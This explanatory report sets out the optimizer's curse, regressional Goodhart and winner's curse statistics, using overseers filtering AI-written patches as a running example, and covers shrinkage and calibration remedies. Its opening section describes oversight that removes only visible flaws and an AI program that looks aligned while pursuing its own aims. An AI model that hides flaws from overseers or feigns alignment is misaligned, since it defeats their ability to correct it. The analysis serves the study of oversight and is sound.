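# What survives an imperfect detector: the optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart as models of selection

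## An imperfect detector as a filter

An imperfect detector is a way of judging options that sometimes errs, such as a human reviewer, a software test or an automatic classifier. People often use one as a filter, keeping the options that look good and discarding the rest. What they keep is usually better than what they started with, but it also tends to include a disproportionate share of options that the detector overrated. Economists encountered this problem in monetary policy, and decision analysts encountered it when ranking projects by estimated value. It now arises in AI safety, where the options are AI systems or their outputs.

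Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 patches for a computer program, and an overseer reads each patch and rejects those that look flawed. Of the 1,000, 700 are sound. Another 200 have visible flaws, which a careful reader usually spots, such as a crash on ordinary input. The last 100 have hidden flaws, which a reader rarely spots, such as a failure that occurs only on February 29. The overseer rejects 5% of the sound patches, 90% of those with visible flaws, and 10% of those with hidden flaws.

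| Type of patch | In the pool | Share that passes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 700 | 95% | 665 |
| Visible flaw | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Hidden flaw | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 77.5% | 775 |

Of the patches that survive the review, 86% are sound, up from 70% before it. Hidden flaws make up 82% of the remaining flaws, up from a third.

AI developers similarly test a system, fix the flaws they find and test again. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes this loop as the practical content of an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A corrigible system lets people correct it, and the hope is that a roughly corrigible system will get better with each round of correction. But if training removes only the flaws that overseers can see, a clean test record can't distinguish a sound system from one whose remaining flaws are all hidden. This is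 a particular concern because, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency*, a search through a rich enough space of programs can find one that pursues its own aims, and such a program has an incentive to look aligned with its designers' aims whether or not it is. How well filtering describes training is disputed, since training changes the candidates as well as choosing among them.

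### Candidates, scores and errors

A candidate is one of the options under judgement: a single behaviour, an output such as a patch, or a whole trained model. Each candidate has a true quality V, which nobody can observe directly when the choice has to be made. The detector assigns a score U. The gap between them is the detector error X, so that

U = V + X.

The equation is true by definition, since X is defined as U minus V. The substantive assumptions in any model are about X, especially how often it takes extreme values and whether it tends to be higher for some kinds of candidate than for others. In this notation, a candidate with a hidden flaw has a low V but usually an X large enough to put its score, U, above the threshold.

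Writing the score as a sum assumes that U and V share a scale, but many detectors produce numbers that only correlate with quality. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same effect in that case using percentiles, which don't require subtracting one number from the other. A typical member of the top 1% by score has lower true quality than a typical member of the top 1% by true quality.

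Two common rules turn scores into a choice. Threshold selection keeps every candidate whose score reaches a fixed bar c. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this rule in its formal account. Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it always keeps a candidate, even from a poor pool where none would reach a threshold. The candidates kept under either rule are called survivors. Selection strength is how demanding the rule is, usually stated as the share kept or as n. The overseer applies a threshold to her own impression of each patch, and her selection is weak because more than three quarters of the patches pass.

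### The statistics the models need

The mean of a quantity is its average over the pool. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures spread in the original units. A detector is unbiased if its errors have a mean of zero, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out before anyone selects on the scores.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such relationship. When quality and error are uncorrelated, the variance of the score is the sum of their variances. If quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and error has one of 4, scores have a standard deviation of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The correlation between score and quality is then 3/5, or 0.6. So a detector can still provide a good deal of information about quality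 when its errors are larger than the differences in quality.

The normal distribution is the bell curve, and its mean and standard deviation fix it completely. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Values farther out quickly become rare. Roughly 1 in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, 1 in 740 more than three, and fewer than 1 in 30,000 more than four. Strong selection draws almost entirely from this far end of the distribution, called the tail. Two error distributions that look alike near the middle can differ enormously in the tail, so the shape of the errors matters as much as their typical size.

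Bayes' rule gives the right way to change one's mind on new evidence, and its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

For a filter, the evidence is that a candidate passed, and the likelihood ratio is the pass rate of sound candidates divided by the pass rate of flawed ones. Before review, the odds that a patch is sound are 700 to 300, or 2.33. Sound patches pass 95% of the time, and 110 of the 300 flawed patches of both kinds pass, or 36.7%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.6, and the odds after review are about 6, which matches the 665 sound and 110 flawed survivors in the table.

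For hidden flaws alone, the same rule gives a much lower ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.90, or 1.06, so passing the review is almost no evidence that a patch is free of them.

### Three questions about the survivors

We can ask whether a filter's survivors have inflated scores, whether they are better than the average candidate, and what share of their remaining flaws is hidden. Discussions of selection often conflate these questions, but a filter can do well on one and badly on another.

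A score is inflated if the mean of X among the survivors is above zero. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Picking the highest estimate causes this because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to contain an upward error. The winner's score is inflated even when all the options are equally good. For three such options, Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to that article, put the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations of the errors.

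The optimizer's curse makes the estimate over-optimistic, but the decision to choose by score may still be perfectly good, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Garrabrant gives similar advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Where the proxy is just the goal plus noise, he recommends taking the option with the largest proxy value. That value will be an overestimate, but the option is still better in expectation than the alternatives.

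That advice depends on the noise being about the same for every candidate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example where it isn't. Five possible actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their worth have normal errors with a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased. Yudkowsky observes that the highest estimate will probably belong to one of the bad five, and a calculation that assumes independent errors puts the chance at about 90%. On average, the action with the highest estimate looks worth about $99 but is really worth about −$17, which is worse than the −$5 average from picking at random.

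The share of hidden flaws has to be considered separately from the accuracy of the overseer's estimate and the overall quality of the pool. She could learn from experience that only 86% of the patches she approves are sound, and correct her expectations to match. Her estimate would then be accurate, and the approved pool would still be better than the original, but 82% of the flaws in it would be of a kind she rarely catches.

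The hidden share of the remaining flaws can rise even as the surviving patches get better, so a high hidden share isn't bad in itself. If the reviewer caught every visible flaw and nothing else changed, the survivors would be 665 sound patches and 90 with hidden flaws. The sound share would rise to 88%, and the hidden share of the remaining flaws would rise to 100%. A high hidden share does mean that more review of the same sort will find little, even though flaws remain. To decide whether to run the filter, the relevant comparison is between the survivors and the average candidate. Inflation matters most to someone who has to budget or plan based on the score.

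### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of the names comes from monetary economics. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* (1990) traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation in a later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). Each central bank had targeted the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997, that a measure ceases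 to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's explanation is mainly about behaviour. Once the authorities use a measure to guide policy, both they and the people they regulate have a reason to adjust to it. But the banks had also chosen the measure that looked best on past data, which would probably have led to some disappointment even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

Smith and Winkler isolated this purely statistical part and named it the optimizer's curse. Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently published overlapping work in 2007. They studied long series of two-way decisions, whereas Smith and Winkler had studied a choice among many options. The winner's curse in auctions has much the same structure. If every bidder makes an unbiased guess at an item's value and bids it, the winner probably guessed too high.

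Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse", and this report follows him in writing U for the measure and V for the true value. He argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that a powerful AI optimising U will tend to end up where U exceeds V. This can happen without malice, because the measure is unusually likely to be wrong where U is very high, and a wider search covers more such places.

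In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant argued that "Goodhart's law" covers at least four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant later set out more formally. His running example is height as a proxy for basketball skill.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect measure selects partly for the measure's error, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter.
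- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme values of the measure the usual relationship with the goal may no longer hold, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: pushing up the measure by a route that does not run through the goal leaves the goal where it was, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different aims arranges to score well on the measure, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

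Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds and also the hardest to avoid, because it arises whenever the measure and the goal differ. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection from a fixed pool. Causal effects require someone to intervene on the system, and adversarial effects require a second agent that responds to the measure. The patches are a fixed pool as long as the model that writes them does not learn from the overseer's rejections.

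The taxonomy does not specify how much harm selection does in a given case. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies. He also gives a counterexample, which Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, another copy of the text, credits to Garrabrant. If score and quality are positively correlated and jointly normal, the highest-scoring candidate will be worse than its score suggests but probably still very good, and picking it remains the best available strategy.

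## Picking the highest score: the optimizer's curse

In best-of-n selection, let w (winner) be the candidate with the highest score and b (best) the candidate with the highest true quality, which may be the same candidate. Suppose the detector is unbiased, meaning that whatever the candidates' true qualities, its error on each candidate would average zero over many scorings. Smith and Winkler proved that the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality, then can't be negative.

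Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in one line:

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The first inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, so subtracting V(b) leaves no more than subtracting V(w). The second holds because w has the highest score. The right-hand side is the detector's error on b. The choice of b depends only on true quality, not on the scores, so this error averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

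The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, which can be larger for some candidates than for others and can be correlated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, add that the disappointment is strictly positive whenever there is a chance of picking the wrong option. They also extend the theorem to biased estimates by removing the bias from each estimate before comparing them.

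Keeping track of what each inequality discards turns the theorem into an equation:

expected disappointment = average of [V(b) − V(w)] + average of [U(w) − U(b)].

The first term is the loss, which is the true quality given up by not picking the best candidate. The second is the margin by which the winner outscored the best candidate. Neither can be negative, so the average loss is at most the expected disappointment.

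### How the gap grows with the number of candidates

Smith and Winkler's first example has three candidates whose true values are all zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The winner's score is therefore the largest of the three errors. For any three numbers, the distance from the smallest to the largest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. The difference between two of these errors has a variance of 2, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2/√π, or 1.13. The average distance from smallest to largest is therefore half of 3 × 1.13, or 1.69. Since the errors are symmetric around zero, the largest is on average half that distance above zero, so the winner's average score is 0.85.

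The winner's score is too high unless all three errors are negative, so it is too high seven times out of eight. With ten candidates it is too high 1,023 times out of 1,024.

For larger n, Ben-Haim compares the distribution of the winning score with that of a single score. If a single score has probability F of falling below some level, all n scores fall below it with probability Fⁿ. Picking the highest of n therefore multiplies the density of scores at that level by nFⁿ⁻¹. With ten candidates, scores around the 99th percentile are about nine times as common among winners as among all candidates, and scores around the median are about fifty times rarer. Averaging over the new distribution gives the expected disappointment.

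| Equally good candidates | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.73. Still, if an overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and she picks the top-scoring patch out of 100 equally good ones, she will overrate it by about 10 points on average.

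Averaging over many choices doesn't remove the inflation. Gelman's *The optimizer’s curse* considers a long series of two-way decisions. If the two options are always equally good, each decision inflates the total estimated payoff by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Over 100 independent decisions, the average inflation per decision will still be close to 0.56, with chance variation of only about 0.08 either way.

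### When the candidates differ in quality

Smith and Winkler observe that equal true values are in a sense the worst case for disappointment, because even perfect estimates couldn't tell the candidates apart. They then gave three options different true values, −Δ, 0 and Δ, to see what would change, and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1. The disappointment figures they printed for this example are wrong. Tim Nieman pointed out the error, and Smith and Winkler published corrected figures in 2007, but the old ones still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

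| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment shrinks as the options spread out, as the original paper claimed, but much more slowly than its figures suggested. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time, and the highest score is still inflated by 0.54 standard deviations on average.

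Smith and Winkler attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation model and gave no further detail. The wrong figures match the winner's average score minus the true value of the best option. At a separation of 1.0, the middle option wins about 22% of the time and the worst about 5%, so the winner's true value averages 0.68. Its score averages 0.54 higher, at 1.22. Subtracting the best option's true value of 1 gives the 0.22 that appeared in the paper. In the equation above, 0.22 is the margin alone and leaves out the loss of 0.32.

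### Errors that the candidates share

So far the errors have been independent, but a detector's errors on different candidates often have a common source. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the ranking of the plans may not change.

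Their simplest illustration has two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one, always by the same amount, and picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high whenever at least one of the two is, which happens 75% of the time. It is too low the other 25%, so on average it is inflated by half the fixed amount. If the two errors always match, the winning estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the average inflation is zero. If they are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the winning estimate is always inflated by the full amount.

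With normal errors there is an exact rule. Suppose the errors on any two candidates have a correlation of r, where r is zero or more, and a standard deviation of σ. Each error then behaves like the sum of two independent parts:

X = σ√r × (a part common to all candidates) + σ√(1 − r) × (a part specific to this candidate),

where both parts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages zero over many occasions. Only the specific parts compete. The disappointment for equally good candidates is therefore the figure for independent errors multiplied by √(1 − r). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to derive the averages of ranked, equally correlated normal variables from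 the independent case, including for negative r.

The square root makes the reduction fairly modest. For ten candidates, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the disappointment from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.09, and halving it requires a correlation of 0.75. At that correlation, the common part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.87σ, so any single winner's score may be far from the truth in either direction, even though the average inflation is only 0.77σ.

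This cancellation depends on ranking candidates against one another, so it doesn't happen with a fixed threshold. An overseer in a lenient mood passes more patches of every kind. Whether a given patch passes depends only on its own score, so if the patches are equally good, the average inflation per survivor over many review sessions is the same whatever the correlation.

An error that is the same for every candidate on every occasion is a bias, which adds to the disappointment without changing the choice. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö consider a case in which every estimate is half a standard deviation too high. With ten equally good options, the total disappointment is 2.04 standard deviations, and selection accounts for 1.54 of that, or about 75%.

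Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tried to make the same division for real projects, using 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure between 2000 and 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. When projects are chosen for low cost instead of a high score, the lowest estimate tends to be too low. The selected projects overran their estimates by $2.77 billion in total, and they attribute only about 24% of this to systematic bias. If they are right, penalising optimistic forecasters would leave most of the overrun in place. Nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so the 24% depends on a statistical model of how estimated and true costs are related. Their simulations also show that the simpler method of comparing estimates with outcomes for the selected projects alone tends to exaggerate the systematic bias, because it mistakes the effect of selection for bias.

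### The winner's curse and other forerunners

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described the effect in auctions in 1971 and named it the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had won everything it bid on in a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. *On Competitive Bidding* models the engineers' claim mathematically and finds that it holds much more generally.

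If the oil under a tract is worth the same to every company, the figures for equally good candidates apply to the auction. With ten bidders and independent normal errors, the highest estimate will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The formula implies that this overestimate should grow with larger errors and more bidders. In the experiment in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, both factors affected how often the curse occurred and how large it was.

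Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates, but they may not reduce their bids enough. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. He predicts that the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but that the winning bid will exceed it.

The same thing happens without rival bidders. K. C. Brown noted it in 1974 in companies' revenue estimates for capital investments, and J. Richard Harrison and James March analysed it in 1984 as "postdecision surprise". *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler cites both and adopts Harrison and March's term.

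### Confidence intervals for a selected winner

Statisticians usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a normally distributed estimate, the range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side. That guarantee applies to an option chosen in advance, but *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows how it can fail for the option that scored highest.

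When n options are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's interval lies entirely above the truth if any error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The probability that none does is 0.975ⁿ. With two options, the interval still contains the truth 95% of the time, but nearly all of its misses are now overestimates. Coverage falls to about 78% with ten options and about 28% with fifty.

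One remedy they develop accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Given the runner-up's score, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below that score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed winning score would be the median of this truncated distribution. Suppose the winner scored 2.0 and errors have a standard deviation of 1. The corrected estimate is 1.97 if the runner-up scored 0, and 1.69 if the runner-up scored 1.0. It drops to −1.3 if the runner-up scored 1.8, because such a narrow win counts as weak evidence under this method that the winner is any good.

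The correction overestimates and underestimates equally often, but it becomes very unstable when there is no clear winner. Another method is to widen the intervals until they cover all the options at once, which for ten independent options means 2.80 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96. These intervals are safe but unnecessarily wide when one option is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. When they applied their corrections to an experiment on matching gifts to charity, the estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the bottom of the conventional confidence interval.

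A simpler remedy is to split the data, using one part to choose the winner and the rest to estimate its value. The errors in the second part didn't affect the choice, so they don't tend to favour the winner. However, the choice is less reliable and the estimate less precise, because each uses only some of the data. Smith and Winkler instead propose a Bayesian method that lowers high estimates before comparing them.

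Splitting the data only removes errors that differ between the two parts. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines studies that train a statistical model to predict outcomes, use it to design a better policy and then use model predictions to estimate how much better the policy is. It found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies, and all but two evaluated the gains in this way. Some used separate models for design and evaluation, but such models tend to make the same mistakes when data are scarce, because their training methods pull uncertain predictions towards zero. A policy that exploits such a mistake in one model will then also score well on the other.

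To measure the effect, Bastani and colleagues simulated a scheme for placing refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no placement policy could do better than random assignment, yet the standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real schemes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that estimates of this size could appear even if the true effect were zero. It doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and the team behind one scheme has since produced new estimates that don't rely on model predictions.

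### Disappointment without loss

The disappointment and the loss can move in opposite directions. In Smith and Winkler's three-option example, disappointment is greatest, at 0.85, when the options are equally good and the loss is therefore zero. At a separation of 1.0, disappointment falls to 0.54 but the loss rises to 0.32. Across the sixteen separations in their table, the loss never exceeds about a third of a standard deviation.

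Choosing by score is clearly worthwhile even at a separation of 1.0. A random pick would be worth 0 on average, the highest-scoring option is worth 0.68, and a perfect detector's pick would be worth 1. Someone who saw only the winner's score and its later result would find the project disappointing and might conclude that the selection method had failed, even though it captured about two thirds of the available gain.

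The winner's score can also be inflated when selection does real harm, as in Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions. The theorem covers both cases because it concerns only the gap between the winner's score and its true quality. Whether selection helped depends on how much the candidates differ in true quality and how large the errors are for each.

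## Independent errors: how selection divides between quality and luck

The simplest model of how much selection helps assumes that true quality and detector error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Independence means that a candidate's quality gives no information about the error in its score. The next section drops the independence assumption.

Suppose an overseer scores 100 patches and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard deviation is 1 point for the patches' true quality and 2 points for her errors. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24.

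### How much of a high score is quality

A patch that scores 5 could have a quality of 5 and no error, a quality of 0 and an error of 5, or any other combination that adds up to 5. A quality of 5 is five standard deviations above average, which almost never happens. A quality of 1 with an error of 4 requires only one standard deviation of quality and two of error, so it is about 22,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with no error.

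For any score u, the probability density of a quality of v and an error of u − v is proportional to

exp(−½ × [v²/Var(V) + (u − v)²/Var(X)]).

The bracket is quadratic in v, so the quality of candidates that score u follows a normal distribution, centred where the bracket is smallest. At that point,

v/Var(V) = (u − v)/Var(X).

On average, then, quality and error contribute to a score in proportion to their variances. Solving for v gives

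average quality at score u = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

For the overseer the fraction is 1/5, so on average a fifth of any score is quality and the rest is error. Her errors are typically twice as large as the differences in quality, but they account for four times as much of the score because the split depends on the squares of these sizes.

The highest-scoring of 100 patches scores 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, or 5.6 points. Of that, 1.1 points are quality and 4.5 are error. The best patch in the pool has an average quality of 2.5, well above the winner's 1.1.

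| Patches scored | Average winning score | Quality of the winner | Error in its score | Quality of the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 | 3.85 |

The overseer's pick always achieves about 45% of the gain she would get with a perfect detector, even though quality makes up only 20% of the pick's score. The 45% is the correlation between score and quality, which is the square root of the 20%. The candidate she picks from 100 is about as good as the one she would pick from five with a perfect detector.

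A more accurate detector can improve selection more than a much larger pool. If the overseer halved her errors to a standard deviation of 1, her pick from 100 patches would have an average quality of 1.77. With her original errors, her pick from 10,000 would average only 1.72.

### Why more selection is safe in this model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula as a model of regressional Goodhart and interprets it as dividing optimisation power between improving quality and selecting for noise. The paper's version also covers nonzero averages by subtracting the average quality and the average error from the score, multiplying the result by the same fraction, and adding the average quality back.

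They also prove an approximate version for errors of any shape, provided quality is normal and the errors stay within a small range. Above the average, candidates become rarer as quality rises, so more candidates have a true quality just below any high score than just above it. More candidates therefore reach that score through an upward error than a downward one. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, candidates that score 3 have an average quality of about 2.97.

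Gao and colleagues point out that because the fraction is the same at every score and is never negative, expected quality always rises with the score. If regressional Goodhart in this form is the only problem, stricter selection can't lower expected quality, although each further improvement requires many more candidates. In their experiment on reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, quality eventually fell as the score rose. They concluded that either the noise broke the selection model's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

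The overestimate still grows as selection gets stricter, and the guarantee applies only to average quality. Among patches with the same score, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.89, so the highest-scoring patch of 100 is worse than the average patch about 11% of the time.

### When some candidates are harder to judge

The formula uses a single error variance for the whole pool, but detectors are rarely equally accurate on everything. Suppose half the patches are short and half are long, and the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on short patches and 2 on long ones. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and long patches are as good as short ones on average. She keeps every patch that scores above 4.

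| | Short patches | Long patches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fraction of a score that is quality | 80% | 20% |
| Share scoring above 4 | 0.017% | 3.7% |
| Average score of the survivors | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Average quality of the survivors | 3.4 | 1.0 |

About 99.5% of the survivors are long patches, the kind the overseer judges inaccurately. A short patch needs exceptional quality to score above 4, whereas a long one can get there with a moderately large error. The few short survivors have an average quality of 3.4, compared with 1.0 for the long ones.

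Best-of-n selection has the same problem. If she picks the highest score from 50 short and 50 long patches, she picks a long one about 99% of the time, and the winner's average quality is about 1.0. If she picked from only the 50 short ones, it would be 2.0, so adding 50 equally good long patches halves the winner's average quality.

In the mixed pool, a higher score can mean lower average quality. Average quality reaches 0.86 among patches that score 2.3, falls to 0.80 among those that score 3.4, and doesn't return to 0.86 until a score of about 4.2. It falls because the share of long patches grows from 71% to 94% between the first two scores, which outweighs the benefit of the higher score. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) describes the same pattern in judging people's ability by their performance.

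This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, which assumes normal errors. The errors in the mixed pool are still independent of quality, but they aren't normal because they come from two normal distributions with different spreads.

The dip does less damage to a threshold rule here, because the survivors also include scores well beyond it. Still, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 discards more than half the survivors and raises average quality only from 0.86 to 0.88. The effect can be much worse in other settings. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* simulates a search over options that include a noisy area, and finds that taking more samples lowers the average true value of the winner. With enough samples, the search does worse than picking at random.

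### Shrinking the scores before choosing

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose in *The optimizer's curse* that the analyst treat each score as evidence about quality instead of as quality itself. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any scores, and a second distribution that describes how accurate the scores are. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to compute an updated distribution for each candidate given the scores, and ranks the candidates by the means of these distributions.

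In the normal model, the formula above gives the updated mean by shrinking each score towards the pool average. The overseer would multiply the scores of short patches by 0.8 and those of long patches by 0.2. A long patch that scores 4 gets an estimate of 0.8, and a short patch that scores 1.5 gets 1.2, so the short patch now ranks higher. A long patch has to score four times as high as a short one to get the same estimate.

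If the prior and the error sizes are right, shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse completely. Given all the scores, each shrunken estimate equals the candidate's expected quality. The choice depends only on the scores, so this also holds for the winner. Unbiased raw scores don't have this property, because they are right on average for a given true quality, which the person choosing doesn't know.

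In the pool of 50 short and 50 long patches, ranking by shrunken estimates raises the winner's average quality from 1.0 to 2.0. Nearly all the gain comes from avoiding long patches that would have won because of large errors.

Shrinkage wouldn't change which of the original 100 patches the overseer picks, but the overseer would expect a quality of 1.1 instead of 5.6. The patches all have the same prior and the same error variance, so shrinkage multiplies every score by the same fraction and preserves their order. When candidates share a prior, shrinkage can change the ranking only if some scores are more accurate than others.

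Accuracy also differs when the alternative to the winner is familiar. If the overseer already has a patch with a known quality of 2, she has in effect a candidate with no measurement error. A new patch would need a score above 10 to beat it, because she has to multiply that score by 0.2.

### Where the prior comes from

To apply shrinkage, we have to know how much of the variation in scores is real, and we can't learn this from the scores alone. A variance of 5 could come from a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, or the other way round.

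With outside information about the errors, one can estimate the rest from the scores. A reader's comment under Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with an estimate of how many coins it contains. The first label, 50, is exact. The others are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these is the true number of coins plus one roll of a 20-sided die minus another.

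The dice contribute a variance of 66.5, and the nine numbers have a variance of 71.5. That leaves 5, or about 7% of the total, for real differences between the boxes. Keeping that fraction of the 60's distance from the nine numbers' average of 48.6 gives an estimate of 49.4, so the exact box is narrowly the better choice. All nine boxes actually held 45 coins. The shrunken estimate was about 4 coins too high, but it was close enough to lead to the right decision.

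A hierarchical model does this more formally by estimating the mean and spread of the prior from the data along with the individual values. Smith and Winkler used such a model, and Gelman recounts in *The optimizer’s curse* that he and his co-authors did too. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the idea to collections of experiments. Its model lets the spread of the prior vary between experiments, so it can shrink some results more than others.

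When the size of the errors is unknown, the overseer could score each patch twice. If her errors are independent each time, the error variance is half the variance of the difference between the two scores. This wouldn't work for a classifier that always gives the same patch the same score, because the difference would be zero however large the errors were.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

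The guarantee against disappointment holds only if the prior matches the pool. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that people's priors will generally be too wide, because they reflect ignorance as well as real variation, so some of the bias will remain. Suppose the overseer thinks quality has a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. She would multiply the winning score of 5.6 by 0.5 and expect a quality of 2.8, but the true quality would average 1.1. The correction would still remove more than half of the overestimate.

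Misjudging the errors can also lead to a worse choice. In the mixed pool, suppose she thinks the standard deviation of her errors on long patches is 1 when it is really 2. She would then multiply their scores by 0.5 and pick a long patch about 78% of the time. On average, the winner's estimated quality would be 2.6 and its true quality about 1.4. This is better than the 1.0 from ranking by raw scores, but well below the 2.0 from correct shrinkage.

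In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves regressional Goodhart. An estimate can be free of predictable error according to the prior and still be consistently too high in practice. More data won't necessarily fix this, because the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, which is a lot to assume when the world is complicated. Demski also doubts that a weighted average of several imperfect measures would withstand heavy optimisation much better than a single one.

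Demski thinks calibration is a better answer to regressional Goodhart. Estimates are calibrated if nobody can improve them by raising or lowering them according to their size. The overseer could have a random sample of her patches tested at length and compare the results with her scores. She would find that quality rises by about 0.2 points for each point of score, and she could correct her estimates without writing down a prior. To improve her choices in the mixed pool, she would need to do this separately for short and long patches.

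As Demski acknowledges, calibration is weakest at extreme scores because they are rare. Of 1,000 randomly chosen patches, only about six would score 5.6 or more, so her correction for a typical winner would rest mostly on extrapolation from lower scores. *AISC team report* raises a related problem for Bayesian methods. The best actions are often far from the cases where designers have good data about true value, so the choice relies heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable the measure is there.

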